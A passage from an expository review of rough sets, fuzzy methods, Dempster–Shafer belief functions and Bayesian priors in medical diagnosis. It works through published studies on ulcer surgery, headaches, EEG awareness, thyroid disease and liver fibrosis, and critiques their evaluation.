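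This is Dempster's 1967 model, with each group mapped to the set of diagnoses found in it. *Rough concepts* (2019) notes that researchers saw very early that the two theories were related. *A note on belief structures and S-approximation spaces* (2018) uses a broader family of approximations that includes rough sets.

The formulas match, but the interval means something different here. In the table, exactly 62.5% of the patients have gallstones. The interval runs from 37.5% to 75% only because the method ignores how many of the boundary patients are ill. A Bayesian would use that information and give a patient with pain but no fever a probability of about 67%.

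The width of the interval depends on how well the recorded findings separate patients and hardly at all on the amount of evidence, which is a serious weakness if the aim is to show how much is unknown. The physician described earlier had records of 10,000 patients, half of whom had the disease. If all 10,000 had identical findings, they would form one mixed group with a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1, the same interval as for the physician with no records. Yet a single record of a patient with the disease is enough to give a belief of 1 for the next patient with the same findings.

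### Seventy-seven ulcer operations

*Rough classification of patients after highly selective vagotomy for duodenal ulcer* (Pawlak, Slowinski and Slowinski, 1986) applied the method to the results of an operation rather than to a diagnosis. Surgeons in Poznań had treated 77 patients with duodenal ulcers by cutting the small nerve branches that supply the acid-producing part of the stomach. The table had 11 attributes for each patient: sex, age, duration of the disease, complications and seven measurements of gastric secretion. The outcome of the surgery was excellent for 58 patients, very good for 10, satisfactory for 4 and unsatisfactory for 5.

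The boundary was tiny. Only three pairs of patients had identical attributes, and only one pair had different results, one excellent and one very good. The accuracy was 0.97 for excellent results, 0.82 for very good ones and 1 for the other two grades.

There were two reducts, each with nine attributes. Pawlak and colleagues then removed more attributes, accepting some loss, and settled on five: complications, duration of the disease, the volume of gastric juice before and after stimulation with histamine, and the acid concentration after stimulation. These five still determined the grade of 70 of the 77 patients with certainty. (The paper gives the "quality" of the classification as 0.95 with all the attributes and 0.83 with five. It defines quality as the share of patients placed with certainty, so the figures should be 0.97 and 0.91.) When Pawlak and colleagues merged the four grades into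 two groups, 68 good results and 9 bad ones, the five attributes separated the groups completely.

The small boundary proves very little about whether the cut-offs for "low", "medium" and "high" measurements were sensible, although the researchers took it as proof that they were. The 11 attributes allow more than 130,000 profiles, and 71 of the 77 patients had a profile that nobody else shared. A group of one can't contain conflicting results, so the method classifies each of those 71 patients with certainty. It would do so even if the results were shuffled at random among the patients.

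The complete separation with five attributes is better evidence, because 30 patients shared a profile with someone else when only those attributes were used. If the nine bad results had been assigned to patients at random, these groups would have separated them from the good ones only about 1% of the time. However, there are 462 ways to choose five attributes from 11, and Pawlak and colleagues were looking for a set that worked well. They did not test their choice on new patients.

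They advised that the operation suits patients with a medium or long history of the disease, no complications or only acute bleeding, and a low or medium volume of gastric juice before stimulation. They were more cautious about who should not have it. Surgeons had selected all 77 patients because they expected the operation to succeed, so the table contains little information about unsuitable patients.

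### Headaches

Tsumoto's headache studies tested rules on patients whose records the program had not learned from. *Extraction of Experts' Decision Process from Clinical Databases Using Rough Set Model* used records of 1,477 patients, with 10 diagnoses and 20 attributes. The program learned rules from nine tenths of the records and tested them on the remaining tenth, repeating this until every tenth had been used for testing.

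Tsumoto noticed that physicians' rules were about twice as long as those that programs found. For example, the physicians' rules for muscle contraction headache and for disease of the cervical spine both start with tender muscles and no headache on jolting the head, and differ only in whether certain other points are tender. Ordinary programs search for the shortest rule that works and drop many of these findings. Tsumoto's program lists the findings shared by all patients with each diagnosis, groups diagnoses with similar lists, and then looks for rules that separate the groups and rules that separate the diagnoses within each group.

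| Source of the rules | Average findings per rule | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 9.1 | 98.0% |
| Tsumoto's program | 8.6 | 93.3% |
| Its predecessor | 5.3 | 88.3% |
| CN2 | 4.8 | 87.0% |
| AQ15 | 4.7 | 86.2% |
| C4.5 | 4.9 | 85.8% |

CN2, AQ15 and C4.5 were standard rule-learning programs of the time. The predecessor also used rough sets and did only slightly better than these programs, so most of the improvement seems to come from the grouping. The physicians' 98% probably overstates their accuracy, since the same experts had supplied the diagnoses in the database.

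Another of Tsumoto's programs had more modest results on 1,477 cases of headache and facial pain. According to KAKEN, Japan's database of research grants, the team split the records at random 100 times. The program's rules for suspecting a disease did worse than those of RHINOS, an existing expert system, and about as well as rules from other learning programs. Its rules for excluding a disease were as good as those of RHINOS.

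Tsumoto (2003), in *Mining Rules of Multi-level Diagnostic Procedure from Databases*, reports 95.2% for a newer version on 52,119 headache patients with 45 diagnoses. But the scores for the physicians and the four older programs match those in the table to the first decimal place, which would be very unlikely to happen by chance with 35 times as many patients. For stroke and related diseases, all five comparison scores are exactly 10 percentage points lower in the later paper, which had 7,620 patients, than in the earlier one, which had 261. Until someone explains these figures, the 2003 comparison is poor evidence that the method performs better than the physicians and the older programs.

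A rule can have no exceptions in a large set of records and still be wrong about new patients. Tsumoto's program searched 31,119 records of allergic reactions to antibiotics and found two unexpected rules for urticaria, an itchy rash. Both applied to patients whose records listed fish under food, one to women and the other to people under 40. Neither rule had an exception in the records. When Tsumoto checked them on 121 new patients, they were wrong about 21, or roughly one in six.

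### Cutting measurements into bands

Rough classification needs attributes with a few distinct values, so someone has to divide continuous measurements into bands. If fever starts at 38 °C, patients at 38.1 °C and 40 °C are in the same group, while a patient at 37.9 °C is in a different one. Narrower bands create more groups with a single patient, and therefore more false certainty, but wider bands mix patients who differ in ways that matter.

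The problem is acute for the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity that can help detect patients who are awake during general anaesthesia. *Anwendung der rough set theorie zur unterscheidung von wach-und narkose-EEG* (2003) describes a study of 40 surgical patients that calculated 52 measurements from each EEG segment and used rough-set methods to discard many of them. The resulting rules correctly classified about 85% of segments as awake or unconscious.

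Ningler, Stockmanns and colleagues (2004), in *Rough Set-Based Classification of EEG-Signals to Detect Intraoperative Awareness*, compared sharp bands with fuzzy ones, which allow a value near a cut-off to belong partly to both sides. With fuzzy bands, their program turned each EEG segment into several entries, one for each combination of bands its values could fall into. Both versions classified about 90% of the test cases correctly. The fuzzy bands took more computation but produced fewer and simpler rules. The exact cut-offs therefore seem to matter less for accuracy here than one might expect.

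Neither figure is good enough for an alarm in the operating theatre. If one patient in 1,000 is awake, and the program correctly classifies 90% of awake patients and 90% of unconscious ones, fewer than 1% of its alarms will be correct.

*Fuzzy-rough sets* use degrees of similarity instead of requiring identical profiles. Suppose the patient at 38.1 °C has the disease, the one at 37.9 °C doesn't, and their similarity is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a common version of the method, the first patient belongs to the lower approximation to a degree of at most 0.1, because a very similar patient is healthy. With sharp temperature bands, the first patient could have counted as a certain case of the disease. Fuzzy-rough sets remove the arbitrary cut-off, but someone still has to decide how similar two temperatures are.

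### One wrong record

Suppose 1,000 patients with fever all have gallstones, but a clerk records one as healthy. The group is now mixed, so all 1,000 patients move from the lower approximation to the boundary. In the eight-patient table, adding one such record would empty the lower approximation and reduce the accuracy from 0.5 to 0.

Wojciech Ziarko's *variable precision* model of 1993 tolerates a few exceptions. With a threshold of 90%, a group counts as certain if at least 90% of its patients have the disease, so the clerk's error would have no effect. The program changes the diagnosis of the exceptions to match the majority and then applies the original method. But some exceptions are real, and this procedure relabels a patient with an unusual disease as a typical case, even though that may be the patient a physician shouldn't miss.

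Ningler, Stockmanns and colleagues (2009), in *Adapted variable precision rough set approach for EEG analysis*, changed the order of these steps. Ziarko's model uses all the attributes to decide which patients are exceptions. Their version first selects a smaller set of attributes and then relabels the exceptions within the resulting groups, so noise in the discarded attributes has no influence. On their noisy EEG data, this removed more attributes and gave fewer rules.

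With a threshold, discarding an attribute can also increase the number of patients who count as certain, an odd consequence that Ningler and colleagues acknowledge. In the jaundice example with a threshold of 80%, only the three patients with fever count as certain, because just 67% of those with pain but no fever have gallstones. If the clinic stops recording fever, the six patients with pain form one group, of whom 83% have gallstones, and all six count as certain. This cannot happen in the original method, and shortcuts for finding reducts rely on its being impossible, so Ningler and colleagues need more computation.

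### Accept, reject or wait

A threshold of 80% or 90% is arbitrary unless it reflects the consequences for the patient. The *three-way decisions* framework, associated with the computer scientist Yiyu Yao, derives two thresholds from the harm each kind of mistake causes. The physician accepts the diagnosis above the upper threshold, rejects it below the lower one, and waits or orders a test in between.

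Suppose that treating a patient who doesn't have gallstones does 10 units of harm, failing to treat one who does have them does 40, and a test that settles the question does 2. If the probability of gallstones is p, treating immediately has an expected harm of 10(1 − p), which is less than 2 when p is above 80%. Sending the patient home has an expected harm of 40p, which is less than 2 when p is below 5%. Using the shares in the table as probabilities, the physician would treat the patients with fever, send home those without pain and test those in the boundary. If the test did 5 units of harm instead of 2, the upper threshold would fall to 50%, and the physician would treat the boundary patients without testing them.

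This uses the frequencies inside the boundary again, but it doesn't address how few patients there are. The 100% share for patients with fever comes from three people. Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model, with s = 2, gives them an interval of 60% to 100%, compared with 40% to 80% for the boundary patients and 0% to 50% for those without pain. With a test that costs 2, none of the three intervals lies wholly above 80% or below 5%, so the table doesn't yet justify skipping the test for anyone.

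## How do fuzzy methods differ, and why are they combined with belief functions?

Fuzzy methods deal with *vagueness*, while probabilities, belief functions and credal sets deal with *uncertainty*. Whether a temperature of 38.2 °C counts as a "high fever" is vague because it depends on what people mean by the term, and a better thermometer wouldn't settle it. Whether the patient has an infection is a question of fact, which a blood culture might answer. Diagnosis usually involves both vagueness and uncertainty, because physicians express much of what they know in words such as "severe pain".

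Straszecka (2012), in *Uncertainty and Imprecision in Medical Diagnosis Support*, objects that many researchers treat the two as one. (Straszecka's term for vagueness is "imprecision", which has nothing to do with imprecise probabilities.)

### Membership degrees and fuzzy rules

A *membership degree* is a number from 0 to 1 for how well a case fits a vague category. For "high fever", someone might choose 0 up to 37.5 °C, 1 from 38.5 °C, and a straight line in between:

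$$\mu(x) = \frac{x - 37.5}{38.5 - 37.5} \quad \text{for } 37.5 < x < 38.5$$

A temperature of 38.2 °C then has a membership of 0.7. Patients at 37.9 °C and 38.1 °C get 0.4 and 0.6, whereas a cut-off between them would put them in separate categories. Someone still has to choose the two end points, and Straszecka mentions patient data and the average opinion of several experts as possible sources.

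CADIAG, an expert system from Vienna, has a rule that links an elevated level of a blood protein, pancreatic oncofetal antigen, to pancreatic cancer. The rule has an occurrence of 0.8 ("often"), which measures how regularly the finding accompanies the cancer, and a confirmation of 0.7 ("strong"), which measures how strongly the finding supports the cancer. Suppose membership in "elevated" rises linearly from 0 at 10 units to 1 at 20 units, so a measurement of 16 has a membership of 0.6. In the simplest form of fuzzy reasoning, the program takes the smaller of this membership and the confirmation of 0.7, so the output for pancreatic cancer is 0.6. At 19 units, the membership would be 0.9 and the output 0.7, the most this rule can give. If a rule has several conditions, the program uses the smallest of their memberships.

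When several rules point to the same disease, a program can keep only the largest output. Straszecka rejects this because the conclusion then rests on very few symptoms. Five findings that each give 0.6 would still give 0.6 together, and the disease would rank below another with a single finding at 0.7. Many other ways to merge the outputs exist, but the best one depends on the application.

### Why 0.7 is not 70%

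A second patient, whose temperature nobody has taken, has a 70% chance of being at 39.5 °C and a 30% chance of being at 36.8 °C. A thermometer reading will settle whether this patient has a high fever, but not whether the patient at 38.2 °C does, because that patient's temperature is already known.

Reading the membership as a probability leads to wrong numbers. Suppose 80% of patients with a clearly high fever have a bacterial infection, compared with 10% of patients with no fever. Treating 0.7 as a probability gives 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59 for the patient at 38.2 °C. But the true share of infections at that temperature could be 30% or 75%, and the only way to find out is to check records of such patients. The share would rise during an outbreak, while the membership would stay at 0.7 because the meaning of "high fever" wouldn't have changed.

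Repeated measurements cause another error. If a second thermometer also shows 38.2 °C, and a program treats each reading as independent support of 0.7 for a high fever, Dempster's rule raises the support to 0.91 even though the patient's temperature has not changed.

A Bayesian can use the likelihood ratio for a temperature of 38.2 °C instead of a word like "fever", and this is the better method if the data exist. Fuzzy sets are more useful when the knowledge comes in words, such as an expert's rule about high fever or a patient's description of pain.

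### When only the word is known

Membership degrees can describe uncertainty when a physician is told that a fever is "high" but not what the temperature is. Suppose one of ten doctors reports that a patient has a high fever, and nobody noted which doctor it was. Seven of the ten call a fever high from 38.0 °C, and the other three only from 38.5 °C. The report therefore gives a mass of 0.7 to "38.0 °C or above" and 0.3 to "38.5 °C or above". A temperature of 38.2 °C is compatible only with the first set, so its plausibility is 0.7.

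Zadeh's *possibility theory* of 1978 generalises this step. A temperature's membership in "high fever" becomes the degree to which that temperature is possible, given the message. The possibility of a range of temperatures is the largest possibility of any temperature in it, and the *necessity* of the range is 1 minus the possibility of everything outside it. Here the necessity of "38.5 °C or above" is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, the same as its belief.

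Possibility is the same as plausibility, and necessity the same as belief, when the sets that carry mass are nested, each inside the next. Belief functions are more general because they also allow sets that aren't nested. In the jaundice patient, for example, the findings left separate masses on hepatitis and on cirrhosis, which possibility theory can't represent because neither set contains the other.

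### Vague diseases

Disease categories can be vague too. Smets (1981) combines fuzzy disease categories with belief functions. In this model, the physician judges how strongly to believe that the patient belongs to a category, given vague and incomplete information.

Scarring of the liver, or fibrosis, can serve as an illustration. A common scale runs from F0 (none) to F4 (cirrhosis). Suppose the membership in "advanced fibrosis" is 0 for F0 and F1, 0.4 for F2, 0.9 for F3 and 1 for F4. A physician has a mass of 0.5 on {F3, F4}, 0.3 on {F2, F3} and 0.2 on the whole frame. A standard way to calculate the belief is to multiply each mass by the lowest membership in its set. For the plausibility, one uses the highest:

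$$\text{Bel} = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.57$$

$$\text{Pl} = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.97$$

If the physician knew that the stage was F2 (moderate scarring), both figures would be 0.4, and only vagueness would remain. But both would also be 0.4 if the physician gave a probability of 40% to F4 (cirrhosis) and 60% to F0 (a healthy liver). The combined figures hide the distinction between vagueness and uncertainty that the two theories were meant to keep, so a program should also show the memberships and masses behind them.

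### Symptoms that carry mass

Straszecka's method treats diseases as yes-or-no categories and symptoms as fuzzy. Straszecka argues in *A choice of uncertainty and imprecision representation for diagnostic reasoning* that earlier systems could use just one measure because of their subject matter. In MYCIN, the uncertainty of the rules mattered much more than the vagueness of laboratory results, while CADIAG relied heavily on symptoms described in words. A more general program would need to measure both uncertainty and vagueness.

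The method puts mass on the conditions of rules, not on sets of diagnoses, and each diagnosis has its own mass function.

1. Experts or a program write rules for each diagnosis, such as "if test X is low and test Y is medium".
2. Each rule gets a mass, which can come from experts or from how often patients with that diagnosis meet its conditions. The masses for one diagnosis add up to 1.
3. For a new patient, the program calculates how well each rule matches, which is the smallest membership among its conditions.
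4. It adds up the masses of the rules whose match is above a threshold. The total is the belief in that diagnosis.
5. The diagnosis with the highest belief wins, and a tie for first place gives no diagnosis.

Straszecka's 2012 example has two tests, X and Y, two diseases and a healthy state. The table shows the rules, the masses and how well each rule matches an invented patient. The patient's result on X is low to degree 0.4 and medium to degree 0.6, and the result on Y is low to degree 0.3 and medium to degree 0.7.

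| Test X | Test Y | Diagnosis | Mass | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | disease 1 | 1/3 | 0.3 |
| low | medium | disease 1 | 1/3 | 0.4 |
| medium | low | disease 1 | 1/3 | 0.3 |
| medium | medium | healthy | 1/2 | 0.6 |
| medium | high | healthy | 1/2 | 0 |
| high | medium | disease 2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| high | high | disease 2 | 1/2 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.5, only one rule counts. "Healthy" has a belief of 1/2 and the two diseases have 0, so the patient is diagnosed as healthy. With a threshold of 0.2, all three rules for disease 1 count, so it has a belief of 1 and becomes the diagnosis. With a threshold of 0.8, no rule counts and there is no diagnosis.

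Straszecka tried these three thresholds on a grid of 10,201 combinations of test values. The best was 0.5, where the membership functions cross. At 0.2, some diagnoses overlapped wrongly or conflicted, and at 0.8, large areas of the grid had no diagnosis. Straszecka also compared the method with ordinary fuzzy reasoning, using a slightly different set of rules. The results were almost identical for thresholds of 0.5 or more. Below that, fuzzy reasoning gave diagnoses in doubtful cases, where the new method often gave none. Straszecka thinks this helps to detect unreliable diagnoses, but concedes it could also be a drawback. The grid contains no real patients, so it can't show which method is right more often.

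These "beliefs" are not beliefs in the usual Dempster–Shafer sense, where beliefs in incompatible diagnoses can't add up to more than 1. At the threshold of 0.2, disease 1 has a belief of 1 and "healthy" has 1/2. The method also adds masses instead of combining findings by Dempster's rule. It is closer to the point scores that physicians used before computers, such as the Crooks index for an overactive thyroid, except that fuzzy conditions decide which points count. Straszecka acknowledges the resemblance.

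### Thyroid disease

Straszecka (2013), in *The Basic Probability Assignment as a Measure of Diagnostic Rules Significance*, used the masses to discard unnecessary rules. The data covered 215 people, of whom 150 had normal thyroid function, 35 an overactive thyroid and 30 an underactive one. Five variables allow 31 combinations of conditions for each diagnosis. Removing the combinations with the smallest masses, step by step, left seven combinations, with three wrong diagnoses. Starting from the most frequent findings instead left six combinations, with two wrong diagnoses.

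Straszecka developed and tested the rules on the same 215 people, which makes the error rate below 1% less impressive. Straszecka also kept the best of up to 7,600 settings, which combined 19 shapes for the membership functions with 20 values for each of two thresholds. Straszecka states that the aim was to check the approach, not to measure its performance.

### Liver fibrosis in hepatitis C

In *Liver fibrosis diagnosis support using the Dempster–Shafer theory*, Porebski, Porwik and colleagues (2018) applied the method to people with hepatitis C, hoping to reduce the need for biopsies. Porębski's doctoral thesis in Polish, *Wspomaganie diagnozy medycznej na podstawie rozmytych reguł warunkowych* (2019), gives detailed results for this problem. The data covered 290 patients with up to 26 recorded attributes, mostly blood tests, but about a quarter of the values were missing. Biopsies had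 placed 129 patients in the low group (F0 or F1), 102 in the medium group (F2 or F3) and 59 in the cirrhosis group (F4). Biopsies can be wrong, for instance if the needle misses the scarred area.

The program selected 18 rules, six per group, each with at most two conditions. One rule for the low group requires a younger patient with a low level of the liver enzyme AST. One for cirrhosis requires a low platelet count and a high level of another enzyme, alkaline phosphatase. The table compares the program's answers with the biopsy results.

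| Biopsy result | Program: low | Program: medium | Program: cirrhosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 114 | 13 | 2 |
| Medium | 43 | 53 | 4 |
| Cirrhosis | 14 | 13 | 32 |

The program correctly diagnosed 199 of the 290 patients, or 69%. (The table omits two patients with medium fibrosis, who presumably got no diagnosis.) Always answering "low" would have been right 44% of the time. The program's errors mostly understated how sick patients were, and it missed 27 of the 59 cases of cirrhosis. Porębski considers the overall result similar to those of earlier classifiers on the same data.

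The 69% is probably too high for new patients, because the program chose its rules using the same 290 people, after tuning a threshold in steps of 0.0005. Missing values may also have raised the figure. Physicians had ordered more tests for sicker patients, so haemoglobin was missing for 66% of the low group but only 27% of those with cirrhosis. Four of the six cirrhosis rules need haemoglobin, red blood cells or potassium, which all follow this pattern. The rules may therefore partly reflect whether a physician was worried enough to order the test.

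Straszecka considers it an advantage that symptoms need not be independent, but adding masses doesn't prevent double counting. Age appears in four of the six rules for the low group. A patient who is clearly young and has clearly low AST satisfies a rule for age, a rule for AST and a rule for both, and the masses of these rules add up to 0.62.

Porębski also merged the medium and cirrhosis groups into one "advanced" group and extracted new rules. Accuracy rose to 76%, with 221 patients classified correctly. Most of that gain came from no longer counting confusion between medium fibrosis and cirrhosis as an error, because the old rules would have classified 216 patients correctly on the same two groups. The new rules missed fewer advanced cases (30 instead of 57) but correctly identified fewer of the 129 patients in the low group (90 instead of 114).

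Porebski and colleagues describe their main advance as distinguishing three stages without a biopsy, and write that other medical tests detect only cirrhosis. But the thesis describes an existing method, FibroTest, which predicts the stage from several blood tests and which physicians consider about as good as a biopsy.

To compare the program with other methods, Porębski used five public data sets instead of the hepatitis patients. Each program learned from nine tenths of the data and diagnosed the remaining tenth, repeating this until it had diagnosed every tenth. The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses for two versions of Porębski's program and the range for seven other programs.

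| Data set | Porębski's two versions | Seven other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Thyroid disease | 96.3 and 95.4 | 82.7–94.9 |
| Appendicitis | 83.6 and 82.7 | 83.1–86.9 |
| Diabetes | 75.9 and 76.1 | 74.6–76.8 |
| Breast cancer | 96.3 and 96.1 | 94.0–97.1 |
| Heart disease | 84.4 and 81.5 | 73.7–83.3 |

The program was competitive while using short rules, which had about two conditions on average. Its accuracy also fell little on new cases. On the diabetes data, one rival's accuracy dropped from 92% in training to 77% in testing, while Porębski's versions stayed at about 76%.

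In an English summary of the thesis, Porębski (*Medical diagnosis support based on fuzzy if-then rules*) concludes that Dempster–Shafer theory and rule selection improved diagnosis. The comparison can't show how much of the improvement is due to the theory, because the rule learners and decision trees used for comparison differ from Porębski's program in many ways. A more informative test would keep the same fuzzy rules and replace the masses with ordinary points.

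### Fuzzy soft sets

Another group of papers starts from a *fuzzy soft set*. In diagnosis, this amounts to a table with a row for each possible disease, a column for each symptom or test, and a membership degree in each cell. The program has to merge the columns and rank the diseases.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2016), in *A novel method to use fuzzy soft sets in decision making*, combine fuzzy soft sets with Dempster–Shafer theory and a measure of ambiguity, and report lower uncertainty as one of their main results. Xiao (2018), in *A Hybrid Fuzzy Soft Sets Decision Making Method in Medical Diagnosis*, also aims to reduce the uncertainty that comes from people's subjective judgement. *A novel approach to fuzzy soft sets in decision making* (2017) presents a related method that calculates each column's uncertainty, then merges the columns with MYCIN's formula instead of Dempster's rule. The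 paper supports this method with three examples, a comparison with an earlier method and an application to medical diagnosis.

A fall in computed uncertainty doesn't show that diagnoses became more accurate, since a program that put all its mass on an arbitrarily chosen disease would have no computed uncertainty. Dempster's rule can never increase the mass on the whole frame, so adding symptoms tends to make the result look more certain whether or not it is correct. When symptoms share a cause, as nausea and loss of appetite often do, most of that added certainty is a mistake.

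Worked examples can show that a method runs and gives a sensible ranking. To show that a new step improves diagnosis, researchers need to count the method's errors with and without that step, in patients whose diseases were independently confirmed and whose records were not used to choose the settings.

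## Can these methods do without a base rate, and what do Bayesians reply?

Physicians often misjudge the probability of a disease because they start from the wrong base rate, so a method that didn't need one would be very useful. Supporters of Dempster–Shafer theory often say they have such a method. According to Smets, a generalised form of Bayes' theorem needs no informative prior, which answers a major criticism of the Bayesian approach, "in particular when used for diagnostic applications". The theorem gives an answer without a base rate, but that answer can be badly wrong when the disease is rare.

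### The generalised Bayesian theorem

The *generalised Bayesian theorem* starts, like an ordinary Bayesian calculation, from how plausible the finding x is under each disease θ. The plausibility of a set of diseases A, given the finding, is

$$\text{Pl}(A \mid x) = 1 - \prod_{\theta \in A} \bigl(1 - \text{Pl}(x \mid \theta)\bigr)$$

Suppose a patient has exactly one of two diseases, and the finding has a probability of 0.8 under disease 1 and 0.3 under disease 2. The plausibility is then 0.8 for disease 1, 0.3 for disease 2, and 1 − 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86 for the pair. The masses are 0.56 on disease 1, 0.06 on disease 2, 0.24 on the pair and 0.14 on the empty set. Removing the 0.14 and dividing the rest by 0.86 gives disease 1 a belief of 0.65 and a plausibility of 0.93.

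Now suppose hospital records show that 1% of such patients have disease 1 and 99% have disease 2. Bayes' theorem gives

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.01}{0.8 \times 0.01 + 0.3 \times 0.99} \approx 0.026$$

The generalised theorem also gives 2.6% once Dempster's rule combines its masses with the base rate. Smets notes that the two theorems always agree when the prior and the likelihoods are ordinary probabilities. So a physician who knows the base rate and leaves it out is making an error, not being cautious. A Bayesian would get a probability between 0.65 and 0.93 only if the base rate were between 41% and 83%, so the interval is a stronger claim than its width suggests.

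More evidence can make the error worse. A second, independent finding with the same probabilities moves the interval to 0.87–0.95, but the correct probability is 0.067.

The median answer to the arithmetic question in the survey of American practitioners was 95%, but the correct answer was 2%. Without the prevalence, the generalised theorem gives an interval of 95% to 100%, so a program that used it this way would repeat the practitioners' mistake.

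### The assumption behind the interval

The mass of 0.56 on disease 1 is 0.8 × 0.7. This is the probability that the patient would have the finding with disease 1 but not with disease 2, if those two outcomes are independent. For such a patient, the finding proves disease 1. But nobody can observe the same patient with each disease in turn, so data on patients can't show whether the outcomes are independent.

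The assumption also makes the result depend on how physicians divide diseases. Suppose disease 2 has two forms, and the finding has a probability of 0.3 under each. A physician who applies the theorem before splitting disease 2 keeps the interval of 0.65 to 0.93 for disease 1. Splitting disease 2 first changes the interval to 0.43 to 0.89, or to 0.02 to 0.80 if there are ten such forms. The theorem's answer thus depends on the length of the list of diseases, even though the vacuous prior does not. With the known base rate, the probability of disease 1 is 2.6% however many forms disease 2 has.

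The theorem can use a base rate that is only partly known. If the physician knows only that at least 90% of such patients have disease 2, the prior assigns a mass of 0.9 to disease 2 and 0.1 to the pair. After the finding, the interval for disease 1 is 0.16 to 0.22, whereas updating every compatible probability distribution gives 0 to 0.23. The wider interval is easier to defend, because the base rate for disease 1 could be 0 as far as the physician knows.

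### Why some credal sets never learn

A credal set can represent complete ignorance by including every possible prior. The probability of disease then ranges from 0 to 1, and no amount of ordinary data narrows that range, a problem called *inertia*. Gong and Meng show that updating every distribution in the set leads to inertia whenever there is no prior information, however strong the evidence.

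This is because evidence multiplies the odds by a finite number, and the set always contains a prior extreme enough to cancel it. Ten independent positive results, each with a likelihood ratio of 18, multiply the odds of disease by about 3.6 trillion. But if the starting odds were one in a quadrillion, the probability of disease would still be only 0.4%, and the set contains priors far smaller than one in a quadrillion. Only a finding that is impossible under one of the hypotheses can move the interval.

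Inertia is awkward for people who adopt imprecise probabilities on the grounds that beliefs should reflect only the evidence. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes this dilemma, which the philosophers Roger White and Aron Vallinder have pressed. Someone who admits every prior can't learn, but the ways to avoid this seem to create new conflicts with the principle. For instance, excluding the extreme priors requires a reason, and by assumption there is no evidence to supply one.

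In *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, Bradley (2022) replies that inertia does not affect a large class of credal sets. Bradley wants beliefs to avoid guaranteed losses, respond to relevant evidence and ignore irrelevant differences in how a problem is presented, and argues that imprecise probabilities meet these demands better than precise ones.

In medicine, a weak assumption is often enough to avoid inertia. *bayesian inference with partially specified priors*, an informal essay, describes someone who feels sick after eating an unfamiliar plant. That person may be unable to give a prior probability that the plant was poisonous, but can easily say it was more than 0.1%. If the base rate of a disease is at least 0.1%, the test with a likelihood ratio of 18 raises the lower probability to 1.8% after one positive result, 24% after two and 85% after three. *Valid and efficient imprecise-probabilistic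 inference with partial priors, II. General framework* (2022) treats the vacuous prior as one extreme of a spectrum of partial priors, and doesn't defend it as realistic or practical.

*Near-ignorance* priors are another compromise. They give an interval of 0 to 1 for the probability that the next patient has the disease, but they exclude the distributions that data would change least. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2009) explains that one example, Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model, is vacuous about the next patient but not about everything. If the prior has the weight of two imaginary patients, for instance, none of its distributions puts nearly all its probability on exactly half of all patients having the disease. A few real patients can therefore outweigh the imaginary ones.

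However, the model stops learning if the recorded diagnoses may be wrong. *Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2007) proves more generally that the model cannot learn if the likelihood is continuous and above zero for every possible disease frequency. Imperfect tests usually meet this condition. For example, with a specificity of 95%, 5% of people would test positive even if nobody had the disease.

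### A distribution over the unknown frequency

Bayesians can also show how much they know by putting a probability distribution on the unknown frequency of a disease. A common choice is the *beta distribution*, written Beta(a, b), which has a mean of a/(a + b). Each patient with the disease adds 1 to a, and each patient without it adds 1 to b. A larger sum a + b means more evidence and a narrower distribution.

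The two physicians who both put a disease at 50% can have very different beta distributions. Beta(1, 1), which is flat from 0 to 1, might represent the physician with no records. Adding the other physician's records of 5,000 patients with the disease and 5,000 without it gives Beta(5001, 5001).

| | No records | 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(5001, 5001) |
| Probability that the next patient has the disease | 50% | 50% |
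| Middle 95% of the distribution | 2.5%–97.5% | 49%–51% |
| Probability that the next two patients both have it | 33% | 25% |
| Estimate after ten more patients, all with the disease | 92% | 50.05% |

The beta distributions show how much evidence each physician has and how far each should revise their estimate when new patients arrive. The objection that a Bayesian can't distinguish 10,000 records from none therefore holds only if the Bayesian reports just the mean.

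Critics reply that the flat distribution still applies the principle of indifference, but to frequencies instead of diseases. Beta(½, ½) also has a mean of 50%, and statisticians often use it when they have no data. After one patient with the disease, it gives 75% for the next patient, whereas the flat distribution, Beta(1, 1), gives 67%. The list of diagnoses still matters, because a flat distribution over the frequencies of all the listed diseases gives hepatitis a higher mean if the list splits it into two entries.

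These differences fade as data accumulate. If 60 of 100 patients had the disease, the two beta distributions would give estimates within 0.1 percentage points of each other. A more lasting disagreement is about how to treat the next patient before those results are in. Both physicians give that patient a 50% chance of having the disease, so a standard Bayesian analysis would recommend the same action to both. Bayesians think this is correct, because the spread of the distribution doesn't change the patient's chance of benefit. Critics such as Walley think a lack of knowledge should be able to affect the decision itself.

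### Borrowing a prior, or trying several

A *hierarchical model* estimates the prior from related groups. Suppose the records of 20 clinics show that the share of jaundiced patients who have gallstones varies around 40%, roughly as Beta(4, 6) describes. A new clinic has seen two jaundiced patients, both with gallstones. The frequency in its own records is 100%, but adding the two patients to Beta(4, 6) gives an estimate of 50%. If 160 of the clinic's first 200 jaundiced patients had gallstones, the estimate would be 78%, close to the clinic's own 80%.

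Data from the 20 clinics don't determine the 4 and the 6 exactly, so a full hierarchical model also puts a distribution on those numbers. Someone has to choose that distribution, but with many clinics the choice usually matters less than a direct guess about one clinic would. A bigger risk is that the new clinic differs from the others. A specialist liver centre, for example, may see far fewer patients with gallstones, and nobody could work this out from the other clinics' records.

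*Sensitivity analysis* repeats the calculation with different priors. In the two-disease example, base rates of 1%, 5% and 10% for disease 1 give probabilities of 2.6%, 12% and 23% after the finding. Finding the base rate at which the conclusion changes is often more useful. Disease 1 becomes more probable than disease 2 only if its base rate is above 27%, so a physician who is sure it is lower can rank the two diseases without knowing the exact figure.

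The arithmetic is the same as for updating a credal set. A Bayesian usually treats the resulting range of posterior probabilities as a check on an analysis that still has one preferred prior, whereas Walley treats the range as the answer. Either way, the range is only as good as the priors included.

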